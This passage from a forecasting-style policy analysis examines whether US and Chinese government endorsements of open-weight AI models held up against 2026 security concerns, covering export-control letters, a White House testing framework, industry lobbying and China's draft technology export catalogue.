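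An exchange of favours between the government and AI laboratories could bind both sides more tightly than a grant. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) argues that developers can't plan around American open releases because they are voluntary one-offs. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law while they cooperate against security threats, including theft of their models. The paper proposes giving that protection only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. If Congress enacted this and a later administration banned the releases, the laboratories could no longer keep their side of the bargain and Congress would have to rewrite the terms, which would make a ban harder to impose. In late 2026 this was only a proposal, and the government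 could still use the risk evaluations to stop a particular model.

### Companies with something to lose

On July 24, 2026, a group of companies and industry organisations published a joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, counted 32 signatories on the first day, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and OpenAI (*Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). A later copy, which does not include Anthropic, lists more than 200 signatories, among them Google, Amazon, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and European firms such as Mistral, SAP and Siemens.

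The signatories asked policymakers to widen access to computing for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation, the use of one model's outputs to help train another, as a normal technique. They wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful uses of it rather than sweeping restrictions.

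They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that prohibition is the wrong response, since defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and closed models can fail or leak too. They wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

That wording matters for a forecast because it leaves room for later restrictions. If attackers use an open model to cause serious damage, the harm will be demonstrated and a restriction will no longer be obviously premature. The signatories also rejected prohibition but did not oppose safety tests before release. A government could require such tests for the strongest open models and fairly point out that the industry's statement allowed for them.

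At the time of the letter, speculation was growing that the Trump administration might restrict open models, according to Chow (2026) in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*. The AI Action Plan had backed open-source AI a year earlier, but the companies with the best access to officials still thought it worth campaigning against a reversal, so they evidently did not regard the plan as binding.

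Companies can punish a reversal more effectively than the public because each one has more at stake. The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a restriction costs 100 million people 2 dollars a year each and five companies 40 million dollars a year each. Both groups lose 200 million dollars a year. Hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting for 2 dollars, but each company would spend 5 million on lobbyists and lawyers to save 40 million a year.

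Companies also meet the conditions for punishing a broken promise, which voters mostly do not. They employ people who can dispute an official's account of the risk, and they can sue, fund campaigns or publish their next model from another country. They would mostly be opposing the new policy itself, not the broken promise, but an endorsement can increase the number of companies that object. If official praise persuades investors to fund businesses that host and adapt open models, a later government that restricts those models will face more opponents.

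A long list of signatories overstates the opposition, though. OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, so a rule against publishing the strongest weights would cost them little and might remove some cheap competition. They gave up little by signing. Companies that distribute or host open models, such as Hugging Face, Together AI and Fireworks AI, would lose much more. Nvidia is both very large and exposed, since it can sell chips to everyone who runs a model on their own machines. How hard Nvidia fights is a better indicator of the strength of the opposition than the number of names on the letter.

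Lobbyists on the other side are not asking for a ban either. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever having advocated one and described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He wants controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. The tests would still weigh more heavily on open models, because testers can be more lenient with a closed developer, which can correct a flaw for every user after release.

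Some officials have their own interests, which mostly concern Chinese models. According to SiliconANGLE, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese laboratories that publish weights, and a senior White House official accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model through distillation.

Lobbying therefore affects some forecasting questions much more than others. A general ban on publishing weights has many well-funded opponents and no prominent corporate sponsor, so forecasters should give it a low probability. Mandatory tests for the most capable models have at least one important corporate sponsor and vaguer opposition.

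The record on chip controls suggests that industry pressure gives limited protection against a policy reversal. Nvidia and others opposed the diffusion rule and the Commerce Department dropped it, although a new administration was likely to discard its predecessor's rule anyway. Eighteen months later the department imposed new chip controls that, according to Morrison Foerster, had major implications for many industries, some of them unanticipated. Chip companies care more about chip exports than about almost any other policy issue, and they could not prevent the new controls, so their support for open weights is unlikely to be a stronger barrier to reversal.

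### Weights that stay published

A later restriction can't recall published weights. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues. A letter like the one that led Anthropic to switch off its models in June 2026 would not affect copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

A restriction on open-weight models prevents only the additional harm that stronger models would have done, because the models already released can still do harm. The benefit is smaller still for a country whose developers are behind. In early December 2026 the best American open model still lagged the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If an American rule had stopped American developers from publishing a model as good as Kimi, people could still have downloaded Kimi itself from a Chinese company.

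A promise to support open-weight AI is easier to reverse because foreign ministries, hospitals and startups that built on a published model can keep using it and would lose only future upgrades. They would be less angry than if the model had stopped working overnight, and their anger would build gradually as the old model fell behind.

Which effect is larger depends on the case. In the earlier model of an endorsement, a government breaks its promise if the value of restricting, R, exceeds the penalty, a. Suppose R is 10 and a is 8. A government that could recall every model would restrict. If it can't recall published models, and only 40 percent of the harm would come from models nobody has published yet, R falls to 4. If users depend heavily on new releases and 80 percent of the penalty remains, a is 6.4 and the government keeps its promise. If users are content with the models they have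 and only 30 percent of the penalty remains, a is 2.4 and the government restricts.

A restriction gains value over time if it works everywhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open models about six months behind the closed frontier and argues that the closed models, if aligned with human interests, will have that long to warn people of a danger, prepare for it and plan a response. If everyone stopped publishing stronger weights, that warning period would grow by a month every month, but if only the United States stopped, Chinese releases would keep it at about six months. The American and Chinese forecasts should therefore be linked. If China stopped publishing its strongest models, an American restriction would lengthen the warning period, and its probability should rise.

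Because published weights can't be recalled, a government that worries about a particular model has to act before the developer releases it. Advance notice of a rule would encourage developers to publish early, which gives officials a reason to use export controls without a comment period or to make a private request to the company. Officials' tone may therefore not change in the weeks before a restriction, and a forecaster shouldn't take their continued praise as reassurance.

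### Rating endorsements by the cost of reversing them

The ratings below are judgments that assume a government wants to restrict the strongest open models after a security shock. They exclude any penalty from voters. If an endorsement takes several forms, its rating should be based on the form that is hardest to undo, as long as that form covers the models in question.

| Kind of endorsement | Who can undo it | How fast | Main cost of reversal | Rating |
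|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark or speech | The speaker or a successor | Same day | Embarrassment | Very low |
| Strategy document | The administration | Days, or by quiet neglect | Complaints from companies that cited it | Very low |
| Agency guidance | The agency | Days to months | Disruption for companies that relied on it | Low |
| Executive order | The president | One signature | Complaints from companies and agencies that had adapted to it | Low |
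| Exemption in an export-control rule | BIS, without prior notice | Days, once officials have drafted the change | Industry lobbying and perhaps a constitutional challenge | Low to moderate |
| Grants, computing time and procurement | The agency, or the legislature in its next budget | Months | Future savings and unfinished work, usually a fraction of the budget | Low to moderate |
| Protection in an ordinary agency rule | The agency, after notice and comment | A year or more | Litigation and the need to justify the change | Moderate |
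| Statutory exemption with an adjustable threshold, as in the EU | The regulator for the threshold, legislators for the rest | Months for the threshold, more than a year for the rest | Little for the strongest models, a legislative fight for weaker ones | Low for the strongest models, high for the others |
| Congressional disapproval of a licensing rule | Congress, by a new statute | Years | Winning a new majority in both chambers | High |
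| Statute that forbids licensing the publication of weights | The legislature | Years | A legislative fight against organised companies | High |

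## The United States: what endorsements of open weights predicted, 2024 to 2026

By the ratings above, the two main American endorsements of open-weight models, an agency report and a strategy document, were easy to abandon. Even so, no federal act had restricted the publication of American weights by early December 2026, although the government had forced an American company to switch off two closed models in June. Comparing each statement with the binding act that followed it shows which parts of the endorsements held.

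### Advice to keep watching, July 2024

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety required the Commerce Department to study models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence on the risks and act if they grew. NTIA thought the evidence was too thin to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be, so a later restriction would not have contradicted the report.

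NTIA warned in *Geopolitical Considerations*, the foreign-policy chapter of its report, that rival countries could use American open models in military and intelligence work and so get around American limits on chip exports. It weighed this risk against the influence America would gain if other countries built on American models instead of a rival's. It did not know how much military risk open models added.

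These arguments assumed an American lead. NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models developed abroad. By late 2026 the best open models were Chinese. This strengthened the argument about influence and weakened the main argument against publishing American models, because a Chinese laboratory gains little from a model worse than its own.

The next binding act was the January 2025 diffusion rule, which exempted open weights. Days later President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that his administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's safety work. The new administration was not bound by advice that Biden's officials had commissioned.

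### The wording of the AI Action Plan, July 2025

The White House reached much the same position on its own. The AI Action Plan's passage headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" gives three reasons for doing so. Startups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, businesses and agencies can use them on data too sensitive to send to a vendor, and academics need them for rigorous experiments. The passage also says America needs leading open models "founded on American values".

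The sentence in America's AI Action Plan that matters most for a forecast says that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", but that "the Federal government should create a supportive environment for open models."

The wording is weaker than the headlines suggested. It describes who makes the decision, but it doesn't rule out a licence requirement, even for the most dangerous models, and it doesn't cover Chinese models. Because the passage includes reasons, it is closer to Delphic guidance than to a promise.

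The supportive environment was supposed to include better access to computing for startups and academics, a new federal research strategy, and an NTIA effort to help small businesses adopt open models. Progress was slow. By November 2026 the administration had taken "a few steps", such as public statements by Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, according to AsiaOne's *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington* (2026). That month two Republican House committee chairs were still asking the administration to give American open-weight developers more computing, 16 months after the plan had proposed it. So the endorsement predicted what the government would refrain from doing better than it predicted what the government would do.

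### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter, June 2026

By spring 2026, closed models had become good enough at hacking to worry an administration that disliked regulation. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version on June 2.

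*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) does not mention open weights. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which officials help choose. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join.

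Section 3(c) of the order is the closest thing American developers have to a formal promise. It provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models, which plainly includes publishing weights. But the clause limits only what officials may do under that section. Another clause preserves every power agencies already hold by law, and a third states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

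Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers and sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs an export licence for a particular item. The letter covered any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including access by Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, so early legal analysis such as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) had to rely on Anthropic's description.

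After Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, Commerce allowed their release to particular trusted partners. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". The episode lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Both models were closed, so this was not a reversal on open weights, but it shows how a restriction on an open model could look. Commerce could send an American developer the same kind of letter shortly before the developer published its weights, without breaching section 3(c), and the public might learn of it only if the developer disclosed it. Such a restriction could also end before a forecasting question closes. A question asked on May 31 about whether any American model would be under this kind of control on July 1 would have resolved "no", even though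 Commerce imposed and lifted one in between. Resolution criteria should therefore cover the whole period, not just its last day.

Officials kept up the pressure on closed models in July. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, they asked OpenAI to limit access to its new GPT-5.6 and began deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, notes that the White House called participation voluntary, while CNBC's sources described something closer to an instruction.

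### What outsiders know about the testing framework

On August 4, officials showed the finished testing framework to staff from the leading AI companies. Only companies taking part in the process would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so everything outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings.

Those people said that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials wanted companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch for review by a mix of officials rather than a single agency. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and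 Haslett (2026) confirmed the exemption with three people familiar with the policy.

Although nobody in Washington had promised to support Chinese open models, the exemption also covers them, according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

The exemption depends on the word "closed-source" in an unpublished definition. The June order defines covered models only by capability. To end the exemption, officials would have to change the unpublished definition and tell the companies. They would not need a comment period or, as far as anyone knows, the president's signature, and outsiders would probably learn about it from a leak. Mitchell reported that officials were already considering the change in August. According to Conner (2026), it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered. The full title of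 Conner's paper, *The Many Open Questions*, calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system.

Ending the exemption would not by itself be a policy reversal in the sense used here, because developers could still refuse a voluntary test. It would become one if the government punished a developer for refusing. After what happened to Anthropic in June, developers may not want to risk refusing.

The White House also left open weights out of a document it did publish. Its August 2026 national security technology strategy names 15 critical areas, and *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) found no mention of open weights or open-source software in the strategy's 24 pages. The omission is very weak evidence of how the government will treat open models, although some readers took it as a snub. The strategy's lists are explicitly incomplete, and open weights are a way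 of releasing a model, not a kind of technology. A government could easily have written the same list whether it planned to restrict open models or protect them. At most, the omission suggests that open weights were not a high priority for the strategy's drafters.

### Whether the exemption will lapse as open models improve

This depends on whether officials compare open models with the best closed ones or with a fixed level of danger.

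If the test is relative, as "state-of-the-art" implies, the exemption for open models would lapse only if one caught up with closed models, which are also improving. Open models' lag at launch has shown no clear trend. Earlier press reports that officials would include open models once they matched the most capable systems fit this reading.

If the test is fixed, the exemption will end once open models reach the threshold. The June order allows this by letting the NSA set a threshold from tests of hacking ability. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models lag closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. At that pace, open models would reach the level that closed ones had in mid-June 2026 between mid-October 2026 and mid-January 2027.

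By Raschka's figures, open models seem to have already passed that point in general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 93 days on December 3, so no publicly available closed model had matched its score before about September 1. Kimi therefore scored higher than Fable 5, which Anthropic was selling in June when Commerce intervened. Ergo, the best American open model, lagged by 177 days, which puts it level with the best closed models on sale around June 9, three days before the letter.

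Anyone can now download a model that beats Fable 5 on this index, and the government had thought Fable 5 too dangerous for foreigners to use. The index measures general ability rather than hacking, however, and Commerce had dropped its restriction on Fable 5 by July. By late November there were no reports that the exemption had changed. This favours the relative reading, or else officials became less worried about June's capabilities once defenders had a few months to prepare. Under either explanation, the exemption is most at risk when an open release closes most of the gap at once, so forecasters should watch the lag at launch more closely than the absolute score.

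### Measures against Chinese open models

Washington discussed many measures against Chinese models in 2026 and had put hardly any into force by late November.

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List | Require a licence to export American technology to them | Commerce examined it in 2025. No listing over distillation by mid-October 2026 |
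| Sanctions for distilling American models | Penalise laboratories found to have stolen intellectual property | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised it in July |
| Ban on Chinese open models | Stop Americans from using them | Under consideration in late August |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them | Two House members introduced it on October 1 |
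| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bar the Defense Department from using models linked to ten named Chinese companies, among others | Pending in mid-October |
| Mandatory disclosure | Make companies post their use of Chinese models on their websites | Treasury and White House staff discussed it in November |

The entries on the House and Senate bills come from *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that officials were considering a ban even though Nvidia and other companies objected.

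The Entity List governs what people send to a company, not what they download from it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) therefore overstates the list's effect in describing a listing as effectively blocking American access to a laboratory's technology. Z.ai, which makes GLM 5.3, has been on the list since January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu, and has continued to publish models that Americans can use.

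The disclosure plan reveals more about the administration's preferences. Officials wanted to discourage Chinese models without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A ban would disrupt many American businesses. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, and Chinese models were the three most used on the marketplace OpenRouter in October. Even a federal website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

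Section 1651 seems the most likely of these to become binding first. Congress passes a defence act almost every year, though the two chambers often drop provisions when they negotiate the final text. The section would also affect American products, because it covers models substantially derived from Chinese ones through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Anysphere, an American company, built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi. A forecaster who treats the section as a measure against Chinese models alone would miss its effect on American companies that build on them.

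### Why the White House wanted Jensen Huang back

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, resigned on November 12, 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of spying for China. The board reinstated him on November 23. Reuters' *Trump Saw Nvidia's Huang As Protector of Open-Weight AI Models, Report* (2026) said that Trump and Vice President JD Vance had personally intervened over the weekend because they were convinced that Huang alone protected American open-weight models. By the next day, Reuters described this as part of their reason. The White House did not comment on the connection, but an official told Reuters that strong support for open weights was the administration's "clear and long-standing policy".

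The president appears to have used an unusual amount of political capital on this endorsement, because he backed the best-known corporate champion of open weights while Congress was raising questions about espionage and chip smuggling. If protecting open models was the main motive, forecasters should take the administration's support more seriously than any strategy document would justify.

But Trump had several other motives. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) lists his worry about the falling stock market, his fear that a Chinese firm would hire Huang, and his loyalty to an adviser who had donated to his White House ballroom. Trump's own disclosure shows that he also held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) refers to the economic fear in its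 headline. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 percent on the day of the reinstatement.

Trump would very probably have made the same calls if Nvidia had no interest in open models. The episode is therefore only slight evidence about open weights, and some of that evidence comes from anonymous people who may have wanted Huang to look indispensable. It is better evidence that the administration's support depends partly on one executive. Luther Lowe of the startup investor Y Combinator told Reuters that political trouble for Huang could be "a harbinger for a crackdown on open weights". Huang was out for 11 days without any reported change in policy, but that is too short to test Lowe's view.

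### Trump's changing remarks on AI risk

Trump's public comments on AI risk changed a good deal that autumn. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month he said on a call with Huang that robots were "not going to be taking over the world", according to The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026). On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" task force under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

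The administration's treatment of open weights barely changed in the same weeks. Trump gave Huang the National Medal of Science on October 8, four days after announcing the task force. The exemption stayed in place, as far as outsiders could tell. Commerce tightened its rules on remote access to chips in mid-November, and officials discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, a requirement that would discourage only foreign weights. Five days after the remark about "bad elements", the White House repeated its support for open models.

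A forecaster who lowered the probability of a restriction after the "hoax" remark and raised it after the "guardrails" remark would have gained nothing from either change. Neither remark was about open weights. But the task force could take much longer than ten weeks to produce a rule, so its first recommendations will deserve more attention than anything Trump said when he announced it.

### Did the promise hold, or did the interests stay the same?

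The administration endorsed open weights in July 2025. In mid-2026 it reviewed and restricted closed models but did neither to open ones. The endorsement may have restrained it, since officials who wanted to test open models would have had to contradict a published plan and a president who disliked regulation. Or the administration might have done the same without the endorsement, because the reasons for supporting open models still applied.

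The best evidence for restraint is that officials acted as if consistency mattered to them. They wrote section 3(c) into the June order, and in November they described their support as long-standing. People who expect no penalty for inconsistency have less reason to advertise their consistency. But a government whose interests hadn't changed would have said the same thing, since it is easy to point out that you have kept your word.

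The Action Plan offers a better test, because one sentence in it left release decisions to developers for both open and closed models. Eleven months later the government made Anthropic withdraw two closed models, and then it began choosing who could use others. If that sentence had much power to restrain the government, it should have protected Anthropic as well. The comparison is imperfect because the plan also promised support for open models. It is still the closest thing in the American record to an experiment, and the promise to leave release decisions to developers failed for the models that officials were worried about.

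The exemption also covers Chinese open models, which no American endorsement did, so officials must have had some reason for it other than keeping their word. Perhaps a voluntary test makes little sense for a foreign laboratory or for weights that are already public. The Biden administration had not restricted open weights either, although the Trump administration felt bound by almost nothing its predecessor had said. Since the two administrations disagreed about most of AI policy, shared interests explain their common practice more easily than a promise that only one of them had made.

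Open models lagged behind closed ones, China led in open models, and companies were lobbying hard. The industry's joint statement came out 11 days before the August briefing, and Huang had met Trump and Lutnick the week before it, according to Newsquawk's *The White House does not plan to publicly release its new framework*, which adds that Nvidia staff took part in the meetings.

The explanations partly overlap, because an endorsement can create some of the interests that later protect it. Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about 800 million dollars in Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open-weight model in October 2026. If the Action Plan prompted such investments, it did make a reversal harder, but Nvidia had its own reason to invest in open models.

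On this evidence, unchanged interests seem about four times as likely as the promise to be the main explanation. That figure is a judgment, and a few observations could change it a lot.

The most useful evidence would come from a case where the government's interests had changed but its promise had not. Suppose an American open model matched the best closed ones, or criminals used one in a serious attack. If the exemption then lasted for months while security officials openly argued against it, that would be strong evidence that the promise restrained the government. If the exemption disappeared within weeks, and nobody inside the government seemed to think the Action Plan was an obstacle, the promise had probably never had much effect.

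A memo or a former official's account could settle the matter sooner. It might show that someone proposed testing open models and that a colleague objected because of what the White House had already said. If the colleague instead objected that open models were too far behind to be worth testing, that would support the other explanation. No such memo or account had become public by late November, although the press reported the framework meetings in some detail.

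Statements by officials who support open models would be much less useful, because both explanations predict them. Changes in wording might be more useful. If the White House stopped saying "open-weight models" and began saying "American open-weight models below the frontier", it could later restrict foreign or frontier models without contradicting the new wording. A government has little reason to narrow its wording that way unless it expects to need that option.

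A change in China could also help distinguish the two explanations. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best models, Washington would lose much of its competitive reason not to restrict equally capable American ones, but the Action Plan's wording would stay the same.

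## China: from promoting open source to drafting export controls

Chinese laboratories were still publishing the weights of their best models in November 2026, almost three weeks after the government proposed requiring export licences for such releases. China has endorsed open source for much longer than the United States and in more documents, so its record is the better test of whether long and repeated support predicts what a government will do.

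### Nine years of endorsements

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan that listed open source among its four basic principles. The five-year plan of March 2021 encouraged companies to open up their software code and hardware designs. By then Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and others had founded the OpenAtom Foundation, which hosts open-source projects under the industry ministry's supervision. In August 2025 a State Council document on using AI across the economy backed open-source AI communities and encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' evaluations.

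China presented the same policy to foreigners in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, three days after the White House's own plan. The Chinese plan called for cross-border open-source communities and the free flow of non-sensitive technical resources. The exception for sensitive resources attracted little notice, but it left Beijing free to later classify some models as sensitive without contradicting the plan.

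The most senior endorsement came at the same conference a year later, in Xi Jinping's speech of July 17, 2026. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) translates the key line as "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." This line was part of the first of Xi's four points. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability".

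Hedges usually deserve more weight than praise, but this one is a standard formula. Webster traces it to a 2014 statement by Xi that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development, and also finds it in China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Because the hedge accompanies every endorsement, forecasters can't use it to predict when a restriction is coming. It does show that Chinese officials never saw support for open source as a reason to give up control.

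These statements were made in plans and speeches, so they would all be easy to reverse, and the few insiders able to punish Xi for inconsistency are unlikely to do so over model weights. However, nine years of repetition made the statements more credible.

### The consultations of June and July

The first public hint of a change concerned technology broadly, not open models in particular. On June 7, 2026, the South China Morning Post's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) described a list of 63 technology sectors that Chinese researchers had drawn up for possible use in sanctions against the United States and its allies. The newspaper noted that China's technology policy had long focused on acquiring foreign technology and catching up, but that officials were now talking more openly about "technology sovereignty" as Chinese firms approached the frontier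 in some fields.

China already had a tool for this in its export catalogue, which bans the export of some technologies and requires permission for a much longer list, as CSET's introduction to its translation of MOFCOM's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains. The July 2025 revision added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, which CSET took as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them. If technologies enter the catalogue once China has something worth copying, the success of Chinese open models made controls on them more likely. The United States, whose open models are behind, has the opposite incentive.

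Talks with companies also began in June. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the commerce ministry led them, the state planning agency took part, and the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and they included an unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars.

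Two events may explain the timing of the talks. The American commerce department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models on June 12, and Z.ai's open model GLM 5.2 had become almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) mentions both in its summary of the Reuters report that made the talks public on July 7. Reuters reported that the restrictions might cover both open-weight and closed models. Officials were also considering limits on funding for AI start-ups, and might make stealing or leaking model technology an offence under the National Security Law.

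The same month, the Financial Times reported that the ministry had discussed limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights while still letting overseas customers use the models as a service, according to OODA Loop's summary, *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that the measures could be included in the next revision of the export catalogue and that people in the industry had warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls.

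Outside analysts disagreed about how seriously to take all this. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, July 8, 2026) cited policy analysts who thought a regulatory shift might be imminent. In August, Webster pointed out that observers had been predicting a crackdown since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, and that open releases had continued. Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control, which was a reasonable reading of the evidence two months before the draft appeared.

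### What the draft covers

The commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 on October 16, proposing to add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 of them as prohibited exports (商务部 [commerce ministry], 2026). Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The public had until November 15 to comment.

The technical limits are in an annex. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine *South Wind Window*, goes through them. The main AI entries are these, with the two hacking entries taken from the ministry's own summary:

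| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category, and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data", the next category down. Also core technology of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or with at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten |
| Agents | High-performing agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that can, for example, coordinate at least 60 others at once or choose accurately among at least 200 outside tools |
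| Computing clusters | None | Technologies for clusters of at least 10,000 accelerator chips |
| Hacking | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted search for software vulnerabilities |

A model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of the three conditions on size and rank. The computing threshold is the same as in the American diffusion rule. The ranking condition is unusual because it applies to whichever models are currently in the top ten. The strongest Chinese models will therefore remain covered however fast models improve, while older ones drop out.

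According to 荣, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks among the top ten. The draft exempts technology that is already in the public domain, so it would make little practical difference to the open models among these. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption does not cover it.

### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

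Under the draft controls, open-sourcing a model in the restricted class would count as exporting technology. In a question-and-answer session carried by the state broadcaster (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the kinds of technology export that would qualify for automatic licensing, along with, for example, Chinese companies' own data centres abroad.

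| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Its weights are already public | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes new weights | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Users reach it through an API, a website or an app | Outside the controls |
| Users run a lightweight version on their own devices | Outside the controls |
| The developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | An export, which can get an automatic licence |
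| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs a licence, normally without the shortcut |

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Caixin, made the same distinction between past and future open releases. Requiring a licence at publication lets officials stop a release, even if they approve every application for now.

The spokesperson promised that exporters would "basically" be able to export as soon as they filed. "Basically" is a small hedge, but unlike Xi's wording on security, it applies to a specific procedure. The ministry could later start taking a month to examine some filings without breaking its promise.

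The prohibited list is a bigger worry for open developers, since the ministry can't grant an automatic licence for something that nobody may export. Developers could not publish a model trained on core data. The ban on malicious-code technology is harder to interpret. Any strong general-purpose model can write code, and GLM 5.3 can write working exploits. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers make clear whether the weights of such a model would contain a prohibited technology. On a broad reading, the ban would cover most of the best open models. The ministry's assurance that the great majority of AI technologies would remain free to export suggests a narrow reading, limited to purpose-built hacking tools.

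Officials presented the draft as a continuation of their support for openness. The spokesperson said the AI entries were meant to keep AI safe and controllable and to encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing, the phrase from Xi's July speech. The spokesperson also said that companies had been able to comment beforehand and that the government's position on international business and technical cooperation had not changed. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), officials and experts likewise paired the controls with a commitment to "high-level openness".

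### The registration rule

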